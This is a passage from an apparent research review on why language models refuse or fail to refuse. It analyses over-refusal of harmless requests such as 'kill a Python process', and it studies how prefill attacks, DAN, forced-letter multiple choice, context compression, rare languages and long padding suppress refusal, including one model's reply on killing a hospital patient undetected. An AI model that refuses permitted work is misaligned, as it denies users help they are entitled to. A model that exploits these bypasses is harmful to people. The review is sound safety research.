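Some evidence supports the premise that jailbreaks use up a margin. When Kwon weakened the prefill attack so that it only sometimes worked, the model was more likely to refuse requests with stronger harm signals. At full strength, the attack defeated nearly every refusal, and the strength of the signal made no difference to whether the model refused. Similarly, an attack that breaks every model can't be used to compare their margins.

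The premise that differences between models are stable is shakier. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested three attacks on seven models and found that an attack's success rate on the same model could vary widely with the context the model already had. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that the ranking of its seven models depended on how the researchers measured success. A single jailbreak score may therefore be a poor estimate of the margin in ordinary use.

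The hardest premise to establish is that ordinary conditions reduce the same margin, and a toy example shows why it matters. Suppose models A and B each refuse a request whenever their signal of perceived harm exceeds 5. For harmful requests, the signal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 in both models. Its mean is 10 in A and 14 in B, so B has the larger margin.

A jailbreak subtracts 6 from the signal. Model A's average falls to 4, half a standard deviation below the threshold, so it refuses only 31 percent of the time. Model B's average falls to 8, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the threshold, so it still refuses 93 percent of the time.

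One natural change raises the threshold from 5 to 9 without affecting the signal. Another makes the model miss the evidence of harm in 30 percent of cases, as it might if it overlooked one sentence in a long document. In those cases the signal averages 0, the same as for a harmless request.

| Condition | Model A refuses | Model B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 99% | Over 99.9% |
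| Jailbreak subtracts 6 from the signal | 31% | 93% |
| Natural change raises the threshold to 9 | 69% | 99% |
| Natural change removes the evidence in 30% of cases | 70% | 70% |

The jailbreak test correctly predicts that A will do worse when the threshold rises, but it has no predictive value when the evidence disappears, because a large margin doesn't help if the model detects no harm.

Checking for a shared signal would have given the wrong answer in both cases. When the threshold rises, the signal in A's failures averages about 7.7, well above the 5 that used to be enough for refusal, so these failures do not look like the jailbreak internally. When the evidence disappears, the signal is low in nearly every failure, as it is after the jailbreak. Checking for a shared repair would not have helped either, because adding 6 to A's signal restores refusal to about 91 percent or more in all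 three conditions. It also makes the model refuse 69 percent of harmless requests.

The toy model also shows why plain requests are a poor test of margins. A test of 100 plain harmful requests would find no failures in either model slightly more than half the time. This may partly explain why jailbreaks changed the order of the safety rankings in *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), where Llama models looked safe under direct prompting but became at least several times more likely to fail under attack.

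### Two objections

Rates of jailbreaks and natural failures can also correlate across models without a shared mechanism. A company that prepares its training data more carefully may produce models that resist jailbreaks better and handle long documents better, for unrelated internal reasons. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found a similar pattern in ten guard models, which screen text for harmful content. The most accurate were also the least sensitive to rewording of their instructions.

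In this case, jailbreak scores would still help someone choose between models, but only until developers trained against the jailbreaks in the test. The scores would then improve while the natural failures stayed the same. A better test would change a single model. Coalson and Hong remove each refusal direction found so far while training the model to keep refusing, which reduced jailbreak success by 90 to 97 percent. If natural failures depend on the same margin, such training should make them rarer too. That result would still need a check that the training had not improved the model in other ways.

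The other objection is that a weakness can be real and shared but almost never matter in ordinary use. Suppose ordinary conditions never subtract more than 1 from the signal in the toy model. Model A then still refuses about 98 percent of harmful requests, and Model B refuses nearly all of them. The gap is about 2 percentage points, compared with 62 under the jailbreak. The jailbreak test ranks the models correctly but greatly exaggerates how much they differ in ordinary use.

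A LessWrong post, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, argues that the weakness behind jailbreaks is broad because safety training teaches models narrow substitutes for the rule against helping people cause serious harm, and these substitutes fail when the input differs from the training examples. One commenter replied that being fooled does not make someone misaligned. Another pointed out that a carefully tuned jailbreak often becomes much less effective when paraphrased.

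Ordinary users are unlikely to come across a jailbreak by accident if it depends on exact wording that took thousands of attempts to find. But the post's list of jailbreaks also includes putting a request in the past tense and translating it into Zulu, and people do both every day without meaning to attack the model.

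## Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. A programmer who asks "How do I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a program, but a model may refuse, apparently because of the word "kill". Over-refusal is the opposite error to answering a jailbreak, and it happens without an attacker.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used test of whether models refuse harmless requests. It has 250 harmless questions of ten types. Some contain a word with a second, harmful meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some apply a violent verb to a harmless target, such as weeds, and others concern video games or the private details of fictional characters. It also has 200 harmful questions that differ from the harmless ones as little as possible, for example by asking how to kill a person instead of a Python process. The harmful questions help identify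 models that avoid over-refusal only by answering everything.

With its original system message, Llama 2 70B Chat refused 38 percent of the harmless questions outright and another 21.6 percent in part. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions with an explicitly harmless context, such as how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, although most of its replies acknowledged the context. Without the system message, it refused 14 percent outright and 15.6 percent in part. Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to lexical overfitting, in which models react too strongly to particular words, but this does not explain every case. GPT-4 refused few of the harmless questions overall but 52 percent of those about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number.

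### The argument for a single threshold

Suppose a model refuses whenever the projection of its activations onto a single refusal direction exceeds a threshold. Jailbreaks push harmful requests below the threshold, and alarming wording pushes harmless requests above it. Lowering the threshold would then stop more jailbreaks but also cause more over-refusal.

Model A in the earlier toy example has a threshold of 5, and its signal for jailbroken harmful requests averages 4, with a standard deviation of 2. If harmless requests with alarming wording produce the same distribution, the model refuses 31 percent of each kind. A threshold of 3 would increase both refusal rates to 69 percent, and a threshold of 7 would reduce both to 7 percent. No threshold can separate the two kinds of request, because their distributions are identical.

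But this trade-off comes from moving the threshold. Further training could reduce both errors at once, even with a single signal. If it moved the average to 8 for the jailbroken requests and to 2 for the harmless ones, the model would refuse 93 percent of the jailbroken requests and 7 percent of the harmless ones with its original threshold of 5. The argument also assumes that alarming wording makes the model represent a request as harmful, and that correct and mistaken refusals use the same direction. Experiments can test both assumptions more directly.

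### Refusal without perceived harm

In Zhao and colleagues' clustering experiment, the hidden states of harmless requests that the models refused tended to resemble those of answered harmless requests at the last token of the instruction. By the end of the prompt, they tended to resemble those of refused harmful requests. Many over-refusals therefore seem to arise after the model has correctly represented the request as harmless. The pattern is reversed when a jailbreak such as DAN blocks refusal. Zhao and colleagues also found that models refuse harmful requests much less often without the template tokens that follow the instruction, which suggests that refusal partly forms at those tokens.

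An alarming word does not always activate the refusal mechanism. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) identifies neurons that respond to harmful requests and reports that they stay inactive for "a murder of crows". This is one familiar phrase, so it may not be typical of the wording that causes over-refusal.

Safety training may teach a model to associate harmless content with refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call such content "refusal triggers". In their example, a model trained to refuse a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents from an office may also learn to refuse harmless requests about retrieving office documents.

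In one experiment, GPT-4o rewrote harmful training requests as harmless ones that kept most of the content. A version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed was then trained to refuse the original harmful requests. Its refusal rate on the harmless rewrites rose from 3.6 to 100 percent. When harmless examples made up 80 percent of the weight in training, the model refused 71 percent of the rewrites, but only 45 percent of paraphrases that had less in common with the training requests.

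Xue and colleagues also found that, in Llama 2, refused harmless requests had activations closer to those of refusal triggers than answered requests did. This is weaker evidence than the change in refusal rates because they measured the activations at the last token, where refused requests tend to look alike whatever caused the refusal. However, the change in refusal rates comes from a simpler training procedure than companies normally use. If the explanation is right, over-refusal can come from an association learned in training, while a jailbreak works by changing the input.

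### Whether both refusals use one direction

Correct and mistaken refusals could still use the same direction even if they have different causes. To test this, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, computed a false-refusal vector w. They averaged the activations for harmless requests that tend to provoke refusal and subtracted the average for ordinary harmless requests. Ablating w in Llama 2 7B Chat raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.3 to 46.1 percent, so w must overlap with whatever produces correct refusals.

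They then removed the part of w along the ordinary refusal direction, using the calculation that ablation applies to an activation. This left a vector w′ at right angles to the refusal direction.

Ablating w′ instead of w left compliance with harmful requests at 3.1 percent, while compliance with a difficult subset of XSTest's harmless questions rose from 13.6 to 57.6 percent. In the paper's main results, the increase was smaller, to 42.4 percent, with harmful compliance at 5.4 percent. After the ablation, the model explained how to "kill the lights" in a room, which it had refused to do before. In four other models, compliance with another difficult set of harmless requests rose by 13 to 26 percentage points, and harmful compliance stayed at about 6 percent or less. These models are older, but the experiment is good causal evidence that over-refusal depends partly on something separate from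 correct refusal.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, argue that this separate part depends on the task. They studied Llama 3.1 8B on sentiment analysis, translation, rephrasing, decryption, and answering questions from a supplied text. They counted a refusal as over-refusal if the task was harmless, even when the text was not. In one example, the user asks the model to translate a question about making chlorine gas at home. Unlike the question about a Python process, this text contains a real sign of harm, and the model's error is that it fails to account for what the user wants done with the text.

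The researchers computed one direction for correct refusals and one for over-refusals, using activations at the last token. They took the average activation for refused harmful requests and the average for refused harmless requests, and subtracted the average for answered harmless requests from each. At layer 17, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.41. The over-refusal directions also differed between tasks, and it took more dimensions to describe 80 percent of the variation among over-refusals than among correct refusals.

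In the middle layers, activations grouped mainly by task. Separation between tasks scored 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1, while separation between refused and answered requests within a task scored only 0.17. Over-refused requests stayed in their task's group, a short distance from the answered ones. Maskey and colleagues concluded that a single direction works for harmful requests but cannot capture over-refusal.

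They then ablated the refusal direction computed from harmful requests and compared the result with a steering method that depends on the task.

| | Before | Refusal direction ablated | Steering adapted to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless tasks | 55% | 25% | 0% |
| Refuses harmful requests | 65% | 20% | 30% |

Maskey and colleagues emphasise that ablation removed more correct refusals than over-refusals. But it also removed more than half of the over-refusals, which is a large effect if the two kinds of refusal depend on different directions. Steering adapted to the task worked better, but it still removed more than half of the correct refusals. The table therefore shows considerable overlap between the two kinds of refusal, with a difference in degree.

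The sample was also small, with only 48 over-refusals used to compute the directions, all from sentiment analysis and translation. In a larger experiment with twelve tasks and 3,725 prompts, the researchers measured how much of the variation in direction between tasks a single direction could capture. In Llama, it captured 79.7 percent for correct refusals and 46.9 percent for over-refusals, a gap of 32.8 points. The gap was only 4.3 points in Qwen 2.5 7B and 6.2 points in Gemma 3 4B. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the two refusal directions was 0.90. Maskey and colleagues therefore describe the over-refusal finding as established in Llama and weaker in the other models.

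Their evidence that the task affects behaviour is stronger. They report that a model may refuse a text for one task but process it for another. Alarming wording alone cannot explain why the over-refusal rate was 36.7 percent for translating a text but 0.5 percent for shuffling its words.

Activation patching of each of the three most influential attention heads reversed only 3 of 49 over-refusals, and none of the 15 heads tested reversed any of ten correct refusals when patched. Maskey and colleagues take this to mean that refusal is spread across many components. The experiment gives no evidence that over-refusals and correct refusals share particular heads.

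### Several directions that act like one control

Joad and colleagues, however, found eleven refusal directions using requests that a model should decline for various reasons. Some requests were harmful, some lacked necessary information, and others asked for something the model could not do or treated it as a person. The directions have similar effects when added to a model's activations, but their cosine similarities were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles.

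The steering tests used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The unsteered model had handled half of each set correctly, so its refusal rate should have been 50 percent on both. At the highest steering strength, each of the eleven directions made Gemma 2 9B refuse more than 90 percent of each set. When a model refuses nearly everything, there is little room for differences between the directions to appear, so they may look more interchangeable than they are.

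At a lower strength of 30, every direction made Gemma refuse 91 to 99 percent of harmful requests, but the share of harmless requests it refused ranged from 38 to 82 percent. The directions had more similar effects in Llama 3 8B, where a strength of 1 led to refusals of 46 to 60 percent of harmful requests and 30 to 34 percent of harmless ones. The claim that all directions produce nearly the same trade-off therefore fits Llama better than Gemma.

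Very weak steering in Gemma appeared to reduce both errors. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 50 percent to between 89 and 97 percent, while refusals of harmless requests fell from 50 percent to between 20 and 29 percent. Steering towards refusal should not make over-refusal less common. One possible explanation is that some of the original refusals did not recur in the test. This evidently happened with Llama, which refused only 26 percent of the harmless requests without steering, although the set was designed to give 50 percent, and it may have happened with Gemma too.

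None of the eleven directions directly represents over-refusal. The one labelled "OverRefusal" contrasts XSTest's harmful questions with its harmless ones, regardless of which harmless questions the model refused. In a separate analysis, Joad and colleagues compared refused harmless requests with answered ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the direction for correct refusals.

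This is much lower than the 0.90 that Maskey and colleagues found in Gemma 3 4B. The gap may be due to the choice of requests as well as the different models. Many of Maskey and colleagues' over-refused requests contain harmful text, so their over-refusal direction may include part of the difference between harmful and ordinary text. How separate over-refusal looks probably depends on which harmless requests researchers use.

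Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for shared features. For each of the eleven categories, they listed the 1,000 features most associated with refusal, and found that 878 to 893 of them were on every list, depending on the layer. They interpret these as a common core of refusal features. But they selected the features using only correct refusals, and ten of the categories drew their harmless requests from the same pool, which would make the lists more similar. The overlap is therefore better evidence that different correct refusals share a core than that over-refusal shares it too.

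Later layers can probably turn activity along several directions into the same refusal, which would explain why steering along different directions has similar effects. If so, over-refusal and jailbreaks share a signal close to the output, which is the weakest grade of sharing defined earlier. This signal is too high in over-refusal and too low in jailbreaks. The results do not establish shared components, and the experiments on perceived harm and refusal triggers suggest that the causes are often different.

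### Emotional wording

If over-refusal comes from an excessive refusal signal, removing the excess should make the model answer. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with matched requests that differed only in whether they began with a first-person statement of emotion. The statement raised refusal of harmless requests from 17.2 to 21.4 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.3 to 22.9 percent in Qwen3 8B. Some of the failures were sympathetic replies that did not answer the question. With only 128 harmless requests per model, the increase in Llama is a handful of requests.

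The emotional statements also increased the projection on the refusal direction for harmless requests, as the single-signal account predicts. The increase was not consistent for harmful requests, which is harder to explain if emotional wording adds a fixed amount to a common signal.

To test whether emotion increases over-refusal by shifting refusal-related features, Miao and colleagues subtracted the average shift that emotion caused along the 32 sparse autoencoder features most closely aligned with the refusal direction. This lowered over-refusal by 2.6 percentage points in Llama and 4.9 points in Qwen, while subtracting a random vector of the same length lowered it by 1.8 points in both. In Qwen, subtracting the emotion shift reversed less than a third of the increase that emotion had caused. A matched correction along the refusal direction alone had no effect in Llama and lowered over-refusal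 by 4.2 points in Qwen.

Much stronger corrections worked better. Multiplying the subtracted shift by 20 in Llama and by 10 in Qwen reduced over-refusal to 7.3 percent in both. In Llama, this is well below the 17.2 percent rate for requests without emotional wording, so the correction did more than reverse the effect of emotion. It probably weakened refusal of harmless requests in general. Llama still refused all the harmful requests, and Qwen's compliance with harmful requests rose only from 0.5 to 2.1 percent. A correction of matched strength along the single refusal direction lowered over-refusal in Llama only to 17.2 percent, which again suggests that one direction does not fully capture over-refusal.

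### Reducing both errors

Simple interventions that reduce harmful answers often make models refuse more harmless requests, as predicted. In Röttger and colleagues' tests, Mistral 7B fully refused only 0.8 percent of harmless questions but also answered very harmful ones. Adding a safety instruction reduced its harmful answers but raised full refusals of harmless questions to 9.6 percent. The steering settings that best restored refusal under Kwon's prefill attack also made the model refuse 40 to 50 percent of harmless requests. Both interventions make refusal more likely without distinguishing well between harmful and harmless requests.

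More selective methods can improve the trade-off. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 generic harmless training examples with 248 that resembled the refusal triggers. Llama 3's refusals of school mathematics problems fell from 95.8 to 1 percent, and its refusals of general harmless requests in a test set fell from 57 to 21 percent. The model became somewhat less safe, answering 2 to 8 percent of harmful requests across three test sets, compared with at most 1.4 percent after training with the generic examples. Before either kind of training, it had answered at least 80 percent.

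*LLM-VA* (2026) reports reducing jailbreak success by 18.5 percent and over-refusal by 22 percent on average across 12 models. Its method aligns internal vectors instead of only changing the strength of one. The result shows that reducing one error need not increase the other, but it does not show that the errors have separate mechanisms. As the toy example illustrates, a single signal that separates harmful from harmless requests more clearly could also reduce both.

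The same model can also make both errors often. In the tests for *LLM-VA*, 81 percent of jailbreak attempts against Mistral 7B v0.3 succeeded, and the model refused 29 percent of harmless requests. Frequent refusal of harmless requests is therefore not a reliable sign that a model will resist jailbreaks.

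## Failures caused by the format of the input

A model that refuses a question in plain English may answer it when it is written as a multiple-choice question, in compressed form or in Yoruba. An attacker can make these changes on purpose, but they also happen when a student uses a quiz app or a Yoruba speaker writes in their own language. If the text is identical in both cases, so are the model's activations. It is still unclear whether the change of form hides the harm from the model, as CodeAttack does, or blocks refusal, as DAN does.

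Failures caused by input format are easier to study than most natural failures because researchers can run the same content in its ordinary form as a matched comparison. Tool schemas, which make a model reply with a structured command, also change the format, but they give the model a way to act as well.

### Multiple-choice questions

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Choices Become Risks* that many of the 14 models they tested gave more harmful answers when they had to choose among harmful options, and that adding an option to refuse greatly reduced this in several of them. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal cause in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 four-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and made open-ended versions by removing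 the options.

Llama refused in about 10 percent of its open-ended replies and Qwen in about 1 percent. With the answer options restored, refusals almost disappeared, even for questions Llama had refused in most of its ten open-ended runs. The models answered these questions correctly about as often as the other questions.

Part of this gap could come from the scoring. Epifantsev and colleagues searched open-ended replies for refusal phrases, but for multiple choice they only checked whether the most likely next token was a letter. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found gaps of about 5 to 20 percentage points between the two formats on tests of properties such as bias and sycophancy, and attributed them to differences in scoring rather than in the models' underlying safety.

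Another experiment avoids this problem by always using the probability that Llama's reply begins with "I" as the score. This word opened 99.5 percent of Llama's open-ended refusals and 1.7 percent of its other replies. For questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, the probability was about 0.5 when the prompt contained just the question and its options. A sentence saying that exactly one option was correct left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. An instruction to reply with only a letter lowered it to about 0.05.

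The instruction, rather than the options alone, therefore removes most of the refusals. Like the prefill attack, it interferes with the words that would begin a refusal, and a model that follows the instruction exactly cannot refuse.

### When the model settles on a letter

To find out when the letter wins, Epifantsev and colleagues used a tuned lens, which estimates what the model would output if it had to answer from an intermediate layer. An older method, the logit lens, passes the layer's activation directly to the model's final step, which converts activations into token probabilities. This often gives poor results because different layers can encode the same information differently. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, therefore added a trained translator for each layer. For an activation h at layer ℓ, the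 lens predicts

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix A and the vector b make up the translator. LN is the model's final normalisation, W gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only the translator, so that its predictions match the model's final output as closely as possible.

In multiple-choice prompts, the probability of the correct letter rises steeply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. Consistent with this, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2024) traced the choice of an answer letter to a small set of specialised components. The probability of Llama's refusal word grows gradually from layer 11 to layer 25 in open-ended prompts but stays near zero at every layer in multiple-choice prompts. Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that letter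 selection happens too quickly for refusal to build up.

The flat refusal curve is weak evidence for this because the researchers trained a separate lens for each format. They trained the multiple-choice lens on prompts that almost never end in refusal, so it would tend to predict little refusal at any layer. The rise of the correct letter is more informative, since the lens cannot distinguish it from the wrong letters without information about the question.

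The refusal direction provides a more direct comparison. At layer 11 in Llama, Epifantsev and colleagues measured these cosine similarities with it:

| Prompt | Similarity to the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Clearly harmful reference prompts | 0.34 |
| WMDP questions Llama usually refuses, open-ended | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| The same questions, multiple choice | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| Harmless control prompts | 0.03 |

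Even in open-ended form, these questions produce a refusal signal only about a quarter of the way from the level for harmless prompts to the level for clearly harmful ones, so it has little room to fall. In multiple-choice form, the signal is almost at the harmless level, and the similarity no longer depends on how often Llama refuses the open-ended version.

The order of the layers is evidence against the idea that choosing a letter suppresses refusal. The refusal signal is already low at layer 11, but the correct letter only becomes likely from layer 15. A later layer cannot affect an earlier one while the model processes the prompt, so something else must lower the signal first. The answer instruction is a plausible cause, but the experiment that varied it measured only output probabilities.

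Epifantsev and colleagues also ablated the ten attention heads that most directly raise the scores of the four letters. On questions that Llama usually refuses in open-ended form, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from about 0.008 to 0.05. Ablating randomly chosen heads from the same layers changed little.

This shows that the heads affect the output, but 0.05 is far below the 0.5 that Llama reaches without the letter instruction. The heads are in layers 24 to 31, too late to explain the low signal at layer 11. Probabilities must also add up to one, so making the letters less likely makes other words more likely even if the refusal signal hasn't changed. The random heads do not control for this because removing them barely lowered the letters' probability. The ablation is therefore stronger evidence for competition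 between letters and refusal words at the output than for letter selection shutting down refusal.

The results for Qwen are weaker. The letter instruction has a comparable effect, but the similarities to the refusal direction are all near zero, and the comparison includes only 67 refused questions. Ablating the letter heads did not restore refusal in Qwen. Epifantsev and colleagues report that this ablation also failed when the system message required a single letter.

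Llama's low refusal signal could fit either jailbreak pattern. The importance of the answer instruction makes blocked refusal more likely, because the instruction changes how the model should reply but not the topic. To confirm this, someone would need to show that activation along the harmfulness direction is still high at the end of the question.

### Compressed context

Long inputs cause safety failures even when they are not compressed, and they take a lot of compute to process. Context compression reduces the compute needed by using an encoder to turn the text into a shorter series of vectors, which the language model receives instead of the original tokens. Developers train the encoder to preserve enough information to reconstruct the text, usually without any examples of refusal.

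Most such systems compress a long document and leave the user's question as ordinary text. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) compressed the whole request as a stress test. They used two encoders, ICAE, which always produces the same number of vectors, and ARC, which produces more for longer texts. The table gives refusal rates before and after compression for their own harmful requests and for two public sets, AdvBench and HarmBench.

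| Model and encoder | Own requests | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.8% → 10.9% | 62.7% → 20.4% | 57.5% → 16.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, ICAE | 97.4% → 85.9% | 99.6% → 91.0% | 99.0% → 77.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | 96.2% → 36.5% | 93.5% → 70.2% | 84.0% → 47.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, ARC | 20.5% → 9.0% | 42.9% → 31.5% | 28.5% → 23.5% |

Refusal fell in every case, though by very different amounts. Some of the fall in the ARC models may have come from extra training, because Nguyen and Lin fine-tuned the encoders on dialogues to make them work with chat models.

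To look for an internal cause, Nguyen and Lin trained a classifier at each layer to predict refusal from the activations on uncompressed prompts, and used its weights as a refusal direction. Harmful requests that the models refused had positive projections on this direction at every layer. After ICAE compression, their average projections became negative, close to those of requests that the models answer. Nguyen and Lin conclude that compression preserves a request's meaning but removes what triggers refusal.

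Llama 2 complicates this conclusion because its average projection collapsed too, yet it still refused 85.9 percent of the compressed harmful requests. A direction learned from ordinary text may not measure refusal properly when the input is compressed, or Llama 2 may also refuse through another mechanism. Nguyen and Lin showed the collapse only in Llama 2 and Mistral v0.2, so it is unclear whether the collapse also happens in Llama 3.1, which lost the most refusals on their own requests.

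Mistral v0.2 fits their account better, and its replies show that a model can still identify the topic of a request after compression. When asked how to kill someone in a hospital, it refused the uncompressed question but answered the compressed one with advice that included avoiding detection. However, a model can write such a reply without representing the request as harmful, so the example does not show whether compression blocked the refusal or masked the harm.

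### Memory Steering

Nguyen and Lin's repair, Memory Steering, changes the compressed vectors before the model reads them. For each training request, they also compressed a copy with the words "This violates your AI safety guidelines" added in brackets. They averaged the vectors for each version and subtracted the average without the added words from the average with them. This gives a steering vector Δ for each position k in the compressed input. The repair is

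$$m_k' = m_k + \alpha\,p_k\,\Delta_k$$

Here m is the compressed vector and α sets the overall strength of the repair. A separate classifier estimates p, the probability that the vector encodes harmful intent, so the repair has little effect on harmless requests.

In Mistral v0.2, applying the repair at a strength of 2 raised refusal of the compressed HarmBench requests from 16.5 to 57.5 percent, the same rate as without compression. On AdvBench, refusal rose from 20.4 to 81.2 percent, well above the 62.7 percent without compression. The excess on AdvBench suggests that the repair does more than restore what compression had removed.

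The steering vector can go further because it represents the effect of telling the model that a request breaks its rules, which ordinary harmful requests do not state. Its success shows that steering can still make the models refuse compressed input, but does not show which part of the original signal was lost. Without the classifier, steering also made the models, especially Llama 2, refuse many harmless requests.

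The classifier can distinguish harmful from harmless requests well enough to keep refusals of harmless ones near zero, so the compressed vectors must still contain information about harm. The failure is therefore somewhat more likely to be blocked refusal than masked harm. But a classifier can detect information that the language model does not use, and nobody has measured whether the model represents the compressed requests as harmful.

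### Languages with little safety training

Models also refuse less often in languages that are rare in their training data. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translated harmful requests into 13 languages. Three models answered 57 to 83 percent of them in Yoruba, but less than 10 percent in English. Ablating the English refusal direction removed most refusals in the other languages too, so the languages seem to share much of the refusal mechanism.

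Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests inside the model, but their measurements do not consistently support this. In Llama 3.1 8B, the separation score was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), yet the model answered 83 percent of the harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5 percent in German.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue instead that models can still distinguish harmful requests in rare languages but often fail to refuse them. They tested three models in 23 languages and found that refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9 percent in common languages to 43.9 percent in six rare ones. A direction in the models' activations, computed from the common languages, still separated harmful from harmless requests in the rare ones, but harmful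 requests projected less strongly onto it. Adding the direction to the activations for requests that a classifier marked as harmful raised refusal in the rare languages to 67.2 percent, while refusal of harmless requests rose only from 9.8 to 12.7 percent.

Aziz and colleagues call this a harmfulness direction. However, they compute it at the last token of the prompt, with much the same method that Arditi and colleagues use for refusal, and ablating it removes refusal. Their results therefore cannot show whether the weaker signal represents harm or refusal.

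*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) also found that models usually still represent harm in less common languages, but with too little projection on the refusal direction. In Yoruba and Zulu, however, its classifiers could barely detect harm in the late layers, which is closer to masked harm. Aziz and colleagues could still detect harm in Yoruba, but they used middle layers and harmless requests on different topics. Ifebi and colleagues matched each harmful request with a harmless one of similar wording, which is a harder test because a classifier can't rely on topic.

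Adding a refusal direction restores refusal more fully in some languages than in others. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that adding the English direction in Qwen 2.5 14B lowered compliance with harmful requests from 24 to 1 percent in Belarusian, but left it at 43 percent in Tajik, down from 92, and at 41 percent in Bashkir, down from 88.

Of the three changes of form, language gives the best evidence that ordinary conditions can use up the same margin as a jailbreak, because the signal falls while harmful and harmless requests often remain distinguishable. If ordinary conditions do this, models with larger margins should keep a larger share of their refusals in rare languages. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, Gemma 2 9B had the highest refusal rate in common languages, and its rate fell from 94.5 percent in those languages to 70.3 percent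 in rare ones. The rates for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B fell from about 85 to about 30 percent. This fits the prediction, but three models are too few to test it, and Gemma may simply understand the rare languages better.

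## Failures in long inputs

A harmful request can also be embedded in a long stretch of harmless text, such as a report, a code base or the log of an agent's earlier work. Unless the software compresses the input, the model still receives every token of the request, so if it stops refusing, the surrounding text must be the cause. Experiments with agents do not support the simplest account, that refusal declines steadily as this text grows.

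### Refusal can rise as well as fall

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested four models as agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with simulated tools, such as a web search or a social media account. They used versions of the tasks that spell out each step, so that lack of skill would not limit the models. They then padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens. In the main experiment, the padding was random tokens placed after the task.

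GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5 to about 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80 percent of harmful tasks without padding and fewer as the padding grew. Its final rate was about 10 percent according to the paper's abstract, but the results section describes a fall by half, which would leave it near 40 percent. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with moderate padding and more often as the input approached its maximum length. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested.

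If longer inputs only weakened the refusal signal, GPT-4.1-nano should have refused even less often as inputs grew. Noise in the decision could raise a low refusal rate and lower a high one, which could explain why both models end near 40 percent, if the results section is right. But a change in refusal is hard to interpret if the model can no longer do the task.

On harmless tasks, GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80 to 40 percent and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. An agent that has lost track of its task can't carry out a harmful one, so Grok's lower refusal rate did not bring a matching rise in harm. A confused agent may also reply that it cannot help, which looks like a refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the added refusals. They also accessed the models through commercial services, whose filters may have affected the results.

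*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) reports a similar rise in refusals on harmless questions. The models read part of an invented encyclopaedia and then had to judge false statements about it, such as a wrong figure for the width of a star. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 0 percent of these questions with 2,000 tokens of text and 89.6 percent with 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 15.4 percent at 2,000 tokens to 78.8 percent at 512,000.

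The models also became worse at finding facts in the text. Haiku's scores on simple factual questions were near-perfect with shorter inputs, but with 128,000 tokens it answered between 38 and 87 percent correctly, depending on the text's format. Replying that there is too little information is sensible when a model can't find the answer, but on a safety test the same reply would look like greater caution.

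### What the surrounding text contains

Longer inputs also tend to differ in content. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on risky instructions with and without a document on a related topic, which averaged about 5,400 words. Every model responded safely less often with the document. The share of safe responses fell from 74.2 to 13.4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 89.9 to 77.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

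Part of this fall comes from the scoring. A model had to respond safely only once when there was no document, but twice when there was one, with the instruction placed before the document and then after it. If the two responses were independent, this rule alone would lower a rate of 74.2 percent to 55 percent. That still leaves most of Llama's decline unexplained.

In a smaller test with four models, related documents reduced safety more than unrelated documents or random words of the same length. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as Lu and colleagues lengthened the text. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words of relevant text, then changed little as the text grew. For these two models, content seems to matter more than length. A related document may supply material for a harmful answer, or make the request look like an ordinary summarising task.

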